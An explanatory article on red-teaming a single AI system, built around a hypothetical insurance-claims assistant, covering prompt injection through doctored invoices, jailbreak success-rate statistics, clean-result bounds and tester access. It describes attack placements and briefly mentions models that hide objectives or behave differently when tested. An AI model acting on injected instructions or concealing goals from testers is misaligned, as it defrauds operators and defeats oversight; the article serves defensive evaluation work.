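# Independent adversarial assessment of a single AI system: what its evidence can support, and why it neither certifies legal compliance nor accepts risk

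## What is an independent adversarial assessment of one AI system?

An independent adversarial assessment is a structured, time-limited test in which an outside person or body, the assessor, acts as an attacker and tries to make one named AI system fail in ways the parties defined beforehand. Practitioners also call it red teaming. Companies commission this work before they launch a product, after they change it, or when a customer or board wants to know how well it resists attack. The assessor gives the company a report with technical evidence of which version of the system it attacked, what it tried, and what worked.

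A hypothetical insurer runs an assistant for home-insurance claims, using a large language model that another company hosts. The assistant reads the invoices, photographs and letters that customers upload. It can also look up customer files and approve payments of up to 500 euros. The insurer most fears an unauthorised payment and the disclosure of another customer's data.

### Where the practice comes from

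The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" when modelling Soviet behaviour. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems.

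People working on generative AI began using the term "red-teaming" widely in 2023. That August, at the hacker conference DEF CON, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models, with tasks such as getting a model to reveal a fake credit card number. In the autumn, a US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition was vague, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists a series of questions it left open, including who should take part, with what resources, and how to report the results.

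Red teaming also lost something when it moved from computer security to AI. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out after DEF CON that typing clever prompts into a chatbot is more like stress-testing software than emulating a break-in. Majumdar and colleagues similarly argue that most AI red teaming looks for flaws in individual models and neglects the products that people build around them. For a company concerned with one particular product, the model alone is the wrong thing to test.

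### The model and the system

An AI model is the trained component alone, such as a large language model that a company accesses through an interface. An AI system is the whole product in use, including the model, its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, filters and human checks. In the insurer's case, the model is the hosted language model. The system also includes the instructions the insurer wrote, the upload page, the customer database, the payment function and the employee who looks at odd claims.

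The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, mainly because of what each system lets it read and do. For example, a fraudster might hide an instruction in an invoice to make the insurer's assistant pay a different account. This is prompt injection, which means planting text in material a model reads in order to redirect it. If the model sat behind a plain chat window, with no database or payment function, the worst result would be a bad reply. With both attached, the result could be theft. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that once a model holds credentials or can act, injected text can cause it to disclose data or change records without authority.

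An attack's success rate can depend heavily on where the tester places the attack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 models in AgentDojo, a test environment in which an AI agent does office-type tasks while planted text tries to hijack it. The same attack text appeared either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool is for, with everything else unchanged. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the tool's output and 74.6% through its description, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 switched order in the ranking when the placement changed. Testing only tool outputs understated the higher of the two success rates by 9.1 percentage points on average but by 1.4 for the median model. A few models therefore account for most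 of the gap, and a tester can't know in advance whether a given model is one of them.

Safeguards outside the model matter as much as entry points. In February 2026 the developer Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat summarised. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding set-up. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the later Opus 4.8, working in a browser, had a rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. These figures come from the developer's own tests and quickly become outdated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios for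 the next model. The insurer's assistant is not a browser agent with Anthropic's safeguards, so these browser results don't transfer to it.

Gringras (2026) concludes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that each configuration needs its own test, although the choice of software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. Gringras scored about 60,000 responses from six models, each asked directly and then through three kinds of surrounding software. Two of the three moved average safety scores by less than two percentage points, but the averages hid opposite effects on individual models. On the same questions about flattery, one type of software lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, with no attacker and no tools to abuse, conditions in which one would expect the surrounding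 software to matter least.

How far to push this is disputed. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with few exceptions, safety questions cannot be answered at the level of the model alone. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures do belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. The answer in a given case depends on whether the harm needs anything outside the model. Instructions for making explosives are dangerous wherever the text appears, so testing the model alone can reveal a good deal. An unauthorised payment requires a payment function, so testing for it means testing the assistant with that function attached.

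### How it differs from other kinds of checking

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" as synonyms. It recommends asking what each exercise is for.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which makes it useful for comparing models. An assessor instead adapts to how the system responds. If the insurer's assistant doesn't follow instructions hidden in an invoice, the assessor tries a letter from a fictitious solicitor. The insurer can use AgentDojo to compare how well two models resist a standard set of injections, but AgentDojo doesn't include the insurer's claims form or its 500-euro rule.

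An adversarial assessment most resembles a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a computer system through faults in its code, configuration or network. The assessment may include all of that, and a good one of the insurer's assistant would check whether a tester can reach the customer database directly. It adds attacks in ordinary language against a component that may answer the same input differently on two occasions. Feffer and colleagues also describe a difference in emphasis, with red teaming modelling a particular adversary and mapping the vulnerabilities that adversary could use.

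An audit checks a system or an organisation against existing written requirements, for instance whether a company runs the risk management process that a law demands. An adversarial assessor is partly there to find what those requirements leave out. Certification adds a certificate, a formal statement by a certification body that a named object meets named criteria for a stated period. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, shows how these activities can complement each other. It recommends that developers and operators use independent security testers, and it leaves the method for judging conformance to a separate document.

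### An engagement from start to finish

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is the most detailed public description of the process, with 15 steps from the decision to test to the follow-up. Contracts vary, but the order of the steps is much the same everywhere.

The assessment begins with a written scope that states which system version, attackers, harms, access and time the test covers, and what it leaves out. The scope is based on a threat model, which describes who might attack and with what access, skill and purpose. For the insurer, the attacker might be a patient policyholder with an ordinary account, or a stranger who can get a document into someone else's claim. An employee with database rights is a different kind of attacker, and the parties should state whether the test covers one. They also agree on whether testers may deceive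 staff, whom testers call if something breaks, and who pays for the damage. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises contract terms on confidentiality and liability, and a ban on subcontracting, because the testers will handle sensitive material.

Then the insurer grants access. The assessor may know only what an outside attacker would know (a black-box test), or the insurer may hand over the design, such as the instructions it gives the model and the rules in its payment filter (a white-box test). Because the insurer rents the model, the model itself will normally stay a black box whatever the contract says. The parties also choose whether to test the live service or a copy. Attacks on the live service can degrade it or set off its alarms, but a copy may behave differently. The insurer would probably set up a copy with invented customers and a payment function that records orders without sending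 money. The assessor should then note every difference between the copy and the live service.

Testers usually attack the model first and then the whole system. A tester looks for wording that the model follows when it appears inside a document, say in white type on a plumber's invoice. The tester then uploads the invoice through the customer page and checks whether the system issues a payment order. Many promising attacks fail at this second stage because a filter catches the text or the payment rules reject the account. Software can do part of the work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one model that writes attacks, a second that judges the results, and the target. Such tools run known attacks quickly and repeatably, but they lack knowledge of home insurance, so people have to devise the attacks that exploit how claims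 work.

In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, human testers who were short of time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to provoke and left harder ones alone. An insurer that cares equally about payments and privacy would do well to reserve testing hours for each.

The parties need to agree on a scoring rule before the first attack. For the insurer, an attack might count as successful if the log shows a payment order for an ineligible claim, or if a file belonging to customer B appears in a session of customer A. The assistant's chat messages are weak evidence either way, because it may announce a payment it never made or, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns, answer politely while sending data out through a tool. Automated judging is unreliable enough to change conclusions. When Gringras compared scoring methods, a simple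 keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under the agreed rule. If no attack succeeds, the test has a clean result, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. The upper bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the result at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

A finding is a documented and reproduced failure of the tested system, so a single successful attack is not enough. The assessor repeats the attack from a fresh session and counts how often it works. An attack on a language model may work only six times in twenty, which is still a finding if the report gives both numbers. Documenting and reproducing a failure requires records, and the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends logging every attack that reaches the system and taking screenshots of successes,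 partly so that someone can run the same attack again after a repair.

The report gives the dates, preconditions and scenarios, and the exact inputs and outputs of the attacks that worked. It also includes the assessor's reasons for counting them as successes, whether the operator noticed them, and usually some suggested remedies. The assessor should report serious flaws before the report is finished. For example, if a doctored invoice empties the claims account, the assessor should phone that afternoon.

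After the insurer has made its repairs, the assessor tests again. At a minimum, the assessor replays the recorded attacks, which exposes repairs that do nothing. Replaying them won't show that a repair merely blocks one phrase, so a careful assessor also rewords the attack, moves it into another kind of document, and checks that honest claimants still get paid. This retest covers only the repaired findings, so the assessor should state in any newly dated report whether it reflects a retest or a new assessment of the whole system.

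### Facts, conformity and risk

Once an assessment report reaches a director, people tend to confuse three acts: assessing the AI system, certifying that it complies with the law, and accepting its risk. Each addresses a different question, and different people have the authority to perform each one.

| Act | Question in the insurer's case | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing technical facts | Did this version of the assistant fail under these attacks? | The assessor |
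| Determining conformity | Does the assistant meet the requirements of a named law or standard? | The provider, a notified body or a certifier |
| Accepting risk | Will the insurer run it with the risk that remains? | The risk owner |

Conformity assessment is the formal process of showing that a product or system meets requirements set in law or in a standard. Depending on the rules, it is carried out by the provider (the company that puts the system on the market or into service), a certification body, or a notified body (an organisation designated under EU law to carry out third-party conformity assessment). An assessor may supply some of the evidence and may also sign an attestation, which is a statement that something specific is true, such as that a test took place under given rules. That attestation does not show whether the assistant meets a legal requirement.

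Residual risk is the risk left after protective measures, and ETSI tells operators to expect some in AI systems whatever controls they apply. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an accountable person to operate the system with that residual risk. The risk owner is the person or body with the authority to make the decision and the duty to answer for it. The Japanese guide also separates testing from decision-making. Testers describe the risk as it appears from the system's side, the managers responsible for the system translate it into business impact, and management approves the improvement plan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* blurs this separation slightly by listing "accepted risks" among the things a red-team exercise reports. A report can record that the insurer has accepted a risk, but the assessor cannot accept it, because the money at stake is the insurer's and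 the assessor has no authority over it.

Suppose the assessor reports that a doctored invoice got the assistant to make a 480-euro payment in six of twenty attempts. The insurer could lower the payment limit, have an employee approve every payment, withdraw the assistant, or decide that fraud on this scale costs less than the staff needed to prevent it. The assessor may recommend one of these options in the report, but someone at the insurer has to make the decision and sign off on it.

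## What does a successful attack prove, and what does a clean result prove?

The doctored invoice that worked in six of twenty attempts proves that the insurer's assistant can pay a fraudulent claim. That remains true of the version the assessor attacked even if the next thousand invoices fail. Twenty attempts without a payment would have proved much less, because an attack that works one time in ten fails twenty times in a row about 12% of the time.

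One successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but no assessor can try every attack, so a clean result can't show that failure is impossible. It can only put an upper limit on how common failures are, and interpreting it mostly means working out how low that limit is.

### What one success establishes

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the term "existence proof" for red teaming that produces examples of bad behaviour, including unforeseen kinds, without trying to count them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that triggers a failure does not show how often the failure occurs.

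So the six successes in twenty measure how often one invoice works for someone who already has it. With so few attempts, even that rate is uncertain, and the usual 95% interval runs from 12% to 54%. The rate also doesn't measure how many fraudsters would come up with such an invoice. The insurer's own fraud records are a better guide to that than the assessor's report.

A single success can also be a scoring error, so a finding needs reproducing. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much this matters for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. They ran four attack methods against five open models, with another model as the judge. When a jailbreak had to pass ten evaluations in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. One method dropped from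 96% to 80%. Some of the test sets had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a rate by ten points.

Removing the randomness from the judge eliminated the drop, so the inconsistency in those tests came from the scoring, not the attacks. Scoring from the payment log avoids most of that inconsistency. But the insurer should not copy the ten-out-of-ten rule, because an invoice that works one time in ten is still useful to a fraudster.

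### The upper bound after a clean result

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

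Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, and considered it good for n above 30.

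| Clean attempts | Upper bound | Rule of three | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% comes back clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The 95% confidence level describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty of that size would come back clean. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, because that probability also depends on what one believed about the system before the test.

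The bound is not a best guess either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use upper 95% bounds to be safe may get worse results when they use those numbers in later calculations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, in drug safety, the rule of three can overstate the frequency of a side effect that has not been observed. If the insurer used the bound to budget for fraud, it would treat an assistant with 20 clean attempts as fourteen times as dangerous as one with 300, although neither had failed.

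The insurer's 300 clean attempts gave a bound of about 1%, so the true rate could still be 0.5%. The table shows that a system with that rate passes this test more than one time in five. A fraudster who then tries 500 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. On average, those 500 attempts produce two or three payments of up to 500 euros each, and a sensible fraudster would reuse whichever wording worked.

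The 1% bound is a rate per attempt, but the insurer cares about the chance that at least one attempt in a whole campaign succeeds. It can reduce that chance without more testing by limiting how many invoices each customer may upload. With a limit of ten, an attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. A fraudster with fifty accounts could still make 500 attempts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on the insurer's checks on new customers.

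Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a clean result can depend on how many times each request is sent. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, once each and with no attack applied. None of the answers counted as harmful under any of their three scoring rules. They then sent each request 100 times with identical wording, and a judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. If every request were equally likely to fail, a failure rate of 0.7% per answer would be enough for about half of them to fail at least once. The model is old, the judge was not independently validated, and some of the answers that passed the looser scoring rules were gibberish. Still, a clean run of 50 single answers did not rule out failure on about half of the requests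 when each was repeated.

Some frauds take several steps, such as opening a claim, getting an invoice past the filter, keeping the amount under the limit and then changing the account number. An assessor can test each step separately from a prepared starting point. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a test supports, using a published record in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps.

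The number of attempts the 40 clean runs cover depends on whether a failure sends the attacker back to the start. If it does, the runs support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that a campaign of up to 169 attempts succeeds with a probability of at most 1%. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the attacker keeps the steps already passed, the same runs cover only 10 attempts. This is because, with a success rate of p per step and B attempts, the risk is roughly B × p^4 when failures erase progress and (B × p)^4 / 24 when they don't. The same test therefore covers more attempts for an insurer that closes a claim after a failed step than for one that lets the customer retry the step.

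Both figures assume that a real attacker does no better at any step than the tested agent did from its prepared starting point. The test doesn't check this assumption. The figures also don't hold if one hidden cause, such as an outage of the insurer's filter, makes several steps easy at once.

### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper bound describes one system in isolation, but a director usually has a more practical question, such as whether the assistant is one of the bad ones or one of the acceptable ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test result favors one of two such possibilities over the other.

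Call the failure rate of the bad system p_u and that of the acceptable one p_s. A clean result is likelier from the acceptable system, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much:

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The odds that the system is bad after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by Λ, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Kaur mostly sets the acceptable rate at half the bad rate, because that is the improvement safety reports most often claim.

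Suppose the insurer thinks the assistant's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 300 clean attempts, Λ is 0.22, and the probability of the 1% rate drops from 50% to 18%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 300 clean attempts give a Λ of 0.86, and the probability of the higher rate drops only to 46%. A given number of clean attempts is weaker evidence when the possible failure rates are lower.

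Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean attempts needed to push Λ down to a chosen threshold τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)], which is roughly −ln τ / (p_u × (1 − r)),

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the bad one. The threshold depends on what a wrong decision would cost, which is for the decision-maker to settle. For a bad rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of half that, halving the odds takes 138 clean attempts and cutting them tenfold takes 458. At a bad rate of 0.1% the numbers are 1,386 and 4,602. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate costs about ten times as many attempts.

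Kaur then applies this arithmetic to the public test sets that AI developers use. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. No failures in 520 gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still have no failures in 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. Solving the upper-bound equation for n instead of p gives the number of prompts needed to bring that chance below 5%. At a true rate of 0.1%, it is 2,995, and the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100. At a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough.

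When the bad rate is low enough, no affordable test is large enough. If 100,000 attempts is the most anyone can run, a clean result cannot even halve the odds once the bad rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, however. An insurer can cheaply send invoices to a copy of its own assistant, so it may be able to run more attempts, and testing for rarer failures may be expensive rather than impossible.

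The most surprising result concerns how a clean test compares with a test in which one attempt succeeded. Kaur measures both in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The two carry equal weight at a bad rate of about

ln(1/r) / (2n × (1 − r)).

For 520 prompts and r of one half, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of 0.13%. For the insurer's 300 attempts, that rate is 0.23%. The clean result is stronger evidence above the threshold, and the failure is stronger below it. With 520 prompts and a rate of 0.1%, the failure provides 0.63 bits and the clean result 0.38. At 1%, the failure provides 2.8 bits and the clean result 3.8.

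In that last pair, a bad system has a 1% failure rate and should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is evidence that the system is acceptable. A clean result is stronger evidence for the same conclusion. The two results are opposing evidence, with the clean result outweighing a single failure, only when the bad rate is in a fairly narrow band, from 0.13% to 0.27% for 520 prompts.

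None of this weakens the existence proof, which concerns whether the system can produce the failure at all. Kaur treats that question separately. If the scoring rule raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can produce it by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 0.01. If the failure is rare, a clean result barely changes those odds, however many attempts were made.

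### Attempts that are not independent

All the formulas so far assume that the attempts are unrelated, but in real tests they seldom are. The insurer's assessor is likely to write a dozen basic attacks and make 25 versions of each by changing the tradesman, the amount or the font. If the assistant ignores one version of an attack, it will probably ignore the others too, so each extra version adds some information, but less than a new attack would.

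Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of attempts per family and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 attempts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 300 attempts have an effective sample size of about 88, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%.

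Kaur cautions that this is a rough approximation and recommends the beta-binomial model, which represents the dependence directly. With the same inputs, it gives about 2.0%. The result depends on the choice of method and also on ρ, which the assessor has to estimate from the results or assume. In the worst case, the assistant reacts identically to every version in a family, so the 300 attempts are equivalent to 12 and the bound is 22%.

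The result also depends on what the assessor counts. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that four of 328 test prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were bad. Kaur points out that nobody can recover the rate per response from what Anthropic published, and responses are what users receive.

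Testers who adapt create a bigger problem. A skilled attacker sends an invoice, sees what the filter catches, rewrites the invoice and tries again. A hundred such rounds are one long attempt, because each depends on the ones before. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial requires a different operator, with nothing carried over from the first.

With n = 1, the upper-bound formula gives 95%, so after one clean campaign, such campaigns could still break in up to 95% of the time. Three clean campaigns by separate teams lower the bound to 63%, which is still too high to be useful. Many assessors would say, with some justice, that they spend their best hours on this kind of work, but its value has to come from something other than the number of clean campaigns.

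The strength of a clean result comes from how reliably the campaign would have found a weakness. If a campaign breaks a bad system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, then failing to break a system lowers the odds that it is bad by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts aimed at a 0.1% failure rate would need about 4,400 clean attempts to lower the odds as much. If the campaign instead breaks acceptable systems 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third, and five clean results in a row would be weaker evidence than one from the first campaign. Kaur made up these percentages to show how the calculation works, and nobody has measured them for a real procedure.

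To measure them, the assessor needs a positive control, which is a system known to have the weakness. The insurer could make a second copy of the assistant with the invoice filter switched off, or with an instruction to trust any letter on a solicitor's notepaper, and give it to the testers without telling them which copy is which. If they break this copy in nine campaigns out of ten, a clean result on the real assistant is evidence that it lacks the weakness, but if they never break it, the clean result shows mostly that these testers don't find this kind of flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

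Much the same applies in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find a report of zero side effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part, and for how long, before they apply the rule of three.

A control also catches breakdowns in the test equipment. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own software, which tests whether safety benchmarks react to changes in wording. On two of the five benchmarks, none of the changed labels in one test reached the scoring code, yet the program still reported ordinary-looking numbers. This was one case study with two small models, and one of the faults they found had been introduced while they were repairing another. In the insurer's case, a test copy might keep reading a stored invoice instead of the one the tester has just uploaded. Three hundred attacks would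 come back clean, but so would an attack on the control, which should have worked.

The control has to resemble the real system closely. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would make the control look more informative than it is. Finding a planted flaw shows only that testers can find similar flaws. Estimating how often the procedure breaks an acceptable system is even harder, because someone must first decide which systems are acceptable. If nobody can, Kaur suggests assuming a high rate, which risks giving the clean result too little weight rather than too much.

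The insurer probably wants both a fixed set of varied attacks and two or three open-ended campaigns, with the results reported separately. A count and a bound make sense for the fixed set. For the campaigns, the assessor should describe the controls and how the testers did on them. Adding the campaign's hundred rounds to the 300 fixed attempts would make the bound less meaningful, even though it would look better.

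### Limits of Kaur's analysis

The failure rates in Kaur's paper are assumptions. Published estimates for leading models are sparse, and Kaur describes the assumed rates as defensible rather than authoritative. The eight test suites measure different things. XSTest, for example, includes 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, so it fits awkwardly in a table of statistical power for detecting harm. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, and a security company has some commercial interest in the finding that a skilled campaign can be worth thousands of prompts.

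The paper's sample sizes are calculated on the assumption that the prompts are independent. Related prompts make a clean result more likely at any given failure rate, so correcting for them raises every sample size. This strengthens the warnings about rare failures, but the reassuring results, such as 299 prompts being enough at a failure rate of 1%, hold only if the prompts are independent.

However many attacks a test includes, a clean result bounds the failure rate only among attacks like those in the test. A clean result on three hundred doctored invoices, for example, puts no bound on the failure rate for letters from fictitious solicitors. Kaur shows that, without some assumption linking the test to real use, the true failure rate could be almost anything, because all the failures might involve kinds of input that the test barely covered. Kaur also compared two public test sets with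 9,089 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. But most of those people were ordinary users, so it is still unknown how closely the test sets resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

The arithmetic still holds. Kaur calls it elementary and traces it to a 1983 article by the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Anyone with a calculator can check that 0.999^520 is 0.594. The upper bound requires only a count of reasonably independent attempts, with no assumed failure rate. The likelihood ratio does require assumed rates, but the insurer can substitute its own. If the answer changes a lot between two plausible inputs, the test was too small to settle the question.

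### When two success rates can be compared

Vendors compare their attack success rates with those of competitors, and an insurer choosing between two models would want to rely on these comparisons. *Red Teaming*, a 2024 workshop paper, argued that such rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". A later paper from the same group, by Chouldechova and colleagues, is more permissive and gives two conditions under which a comparison is sound. Everyone who wrote it works at Microsoft, which sells AI systems that others rank by attack success rate, but its examples come from published studies and are easy to follow.

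One condition is that the two numbers must measure the same thing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. Giving one side more attempts is the standard way to violate it. In a study the paper re-examines, one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and a rival 31%. The first method generated 392 answers per request and counted as successful if the one selected from them was harmful, while the rival generated only one answer. A request that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time will draw at least one in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the gap might reflect only the number of tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that makes answers more random, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 sophisticated methods in another study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different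 judge.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on the open model Vicuna by changing how they were run. At first, an attack that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in science fiction by 64% to 32%. When they gave the science-fiction attack five answers instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the science-fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. The change affected both how the rewriting attack searched and how many answers it got, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. They also didn't repeat it to measure how much the rates vary between runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test and reporting the success rate at several attempt counts, because testers who choose the number afterwards can pick a flattering one.

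The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that the test has to measure what it claims to. Sometimes a test fails this condition because of its prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a published study and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

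More often the error comes from the judge. Suppose two systems both fail on exactly half of the attacks, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge will report a 60% failure rate for one system if it catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless answers, but 46% for the other if it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't fix this, because its error rates can differ between them, so the paper recommends that testers report the judge's errors separately for each system.

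The scoring rule can affect the measured success rate more than anything the attacker does. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and scored the answers in several ways. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a judge model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. In one batch of 50 answers, 31 only translated the request back into English.

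The insurer can make more reliable comparisons than most of these studies. To compare the assistant before and after a repair, the assessor can replay the same attacks the same number of times and count payment orders in the log, so no judge is needed. The same method works for comparing two candidate models, as long as the assessor tests each one inside the full assistant with the same filters and tools.

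Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes far more attempts than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 3,679 attempts on each system. With 400 on each, the test would miss the difference four times out of five.

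## How do access, effort and later changes limit a result?

The insurer's 300 attempts, none of them successful, gave an upper bound of about 1% on the attack success rate. But the assessor could examine only some parts of the assistant, had a limited number of days, and attacked the version running that week. Another assessor with the design documents and an extra month might have found an invoice that worked. If the insurer moves to a new model in the spring, the figure will describe a version no longer in use.

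### What the assessor can see

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed a scale of access to AI models. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use it in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* to judge what testers can check. The table follows their definitions of the four main levels. A fifth level covers state bodies that have access by law, as in China.

| Level | What the assessor gets | What it can support | What it leaves open |
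|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The normal interface, with inputs going in and answers coming out | That a failure exists, and how often it occurs among the attacks tried | Why it occurs, and what untried inputs would do |
| Documentation | Descriptions of the design and summaries of the training data as well | What the company says it built, and where to aim attacks | Whether the documents match the running product |
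| Partial internals | Some of the model's internal values during a run, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on a secured computer | Whether an internal signal accompanies a behaviour such as deception | Whether the signal would appear in situations nobody tried |
| Full weights and code | The trained parameters, the training data and the training process | Comparisons of the model before and after its safety training | What most of the parameters do, which nobody can yet read off |

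The scale was made for models, and a whole system rarely fits on one level. The insurer can hand over everything it wrote itself, including the instructions, the filter and the payment rules, but the rented model remains a black box. The report should therefore describe the access to each part separately.

Reading code can show that a system won't take a particular action, which no number of failed attacks can establish. Suppose the payment function consists of forty lines of ordinary code that reject any order above 500 euros. A reviewer who reads those lines and confirms that no other route leads to the bank can say that the assistant won't pay 501 euros, whatever the invoice contains. Nobody can show in the same way whether the model will obey an instruction hidden in a letter, so the insurer gains a good deal by moving its most important limits out of the model and into code that someone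 can inspect.

More access also makes a clean result more convincing. An assessor who knows the filter's rules and still can't get past them provides stronger evidence than one who had to guess. But a successful attack may then rely on knowledge that a fraudster wouldn't have. The report should state what the attacker needed to know, so the insurer can judge whether an employee, or a stranger who had probed the claims page for months, could know it too.

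### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and guidelines now call for assurances that testers can't provide with the access they have. They use "audit gap" for the difference between the access those assurances require and the access independent testers can get. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence doesn't justify the claim.

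In their account, testing behaviour is enough to show that a model has some capability, or to measure its bias and its robustness against specified inputs, but not to show that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues without revealing it. A model that suppresses such a goal during tests passes every test with the same probability as a model that never had one. The likelihood ratio from the previous section is therefore 1, and the odds stay the same after 300 clean attempts or three million.

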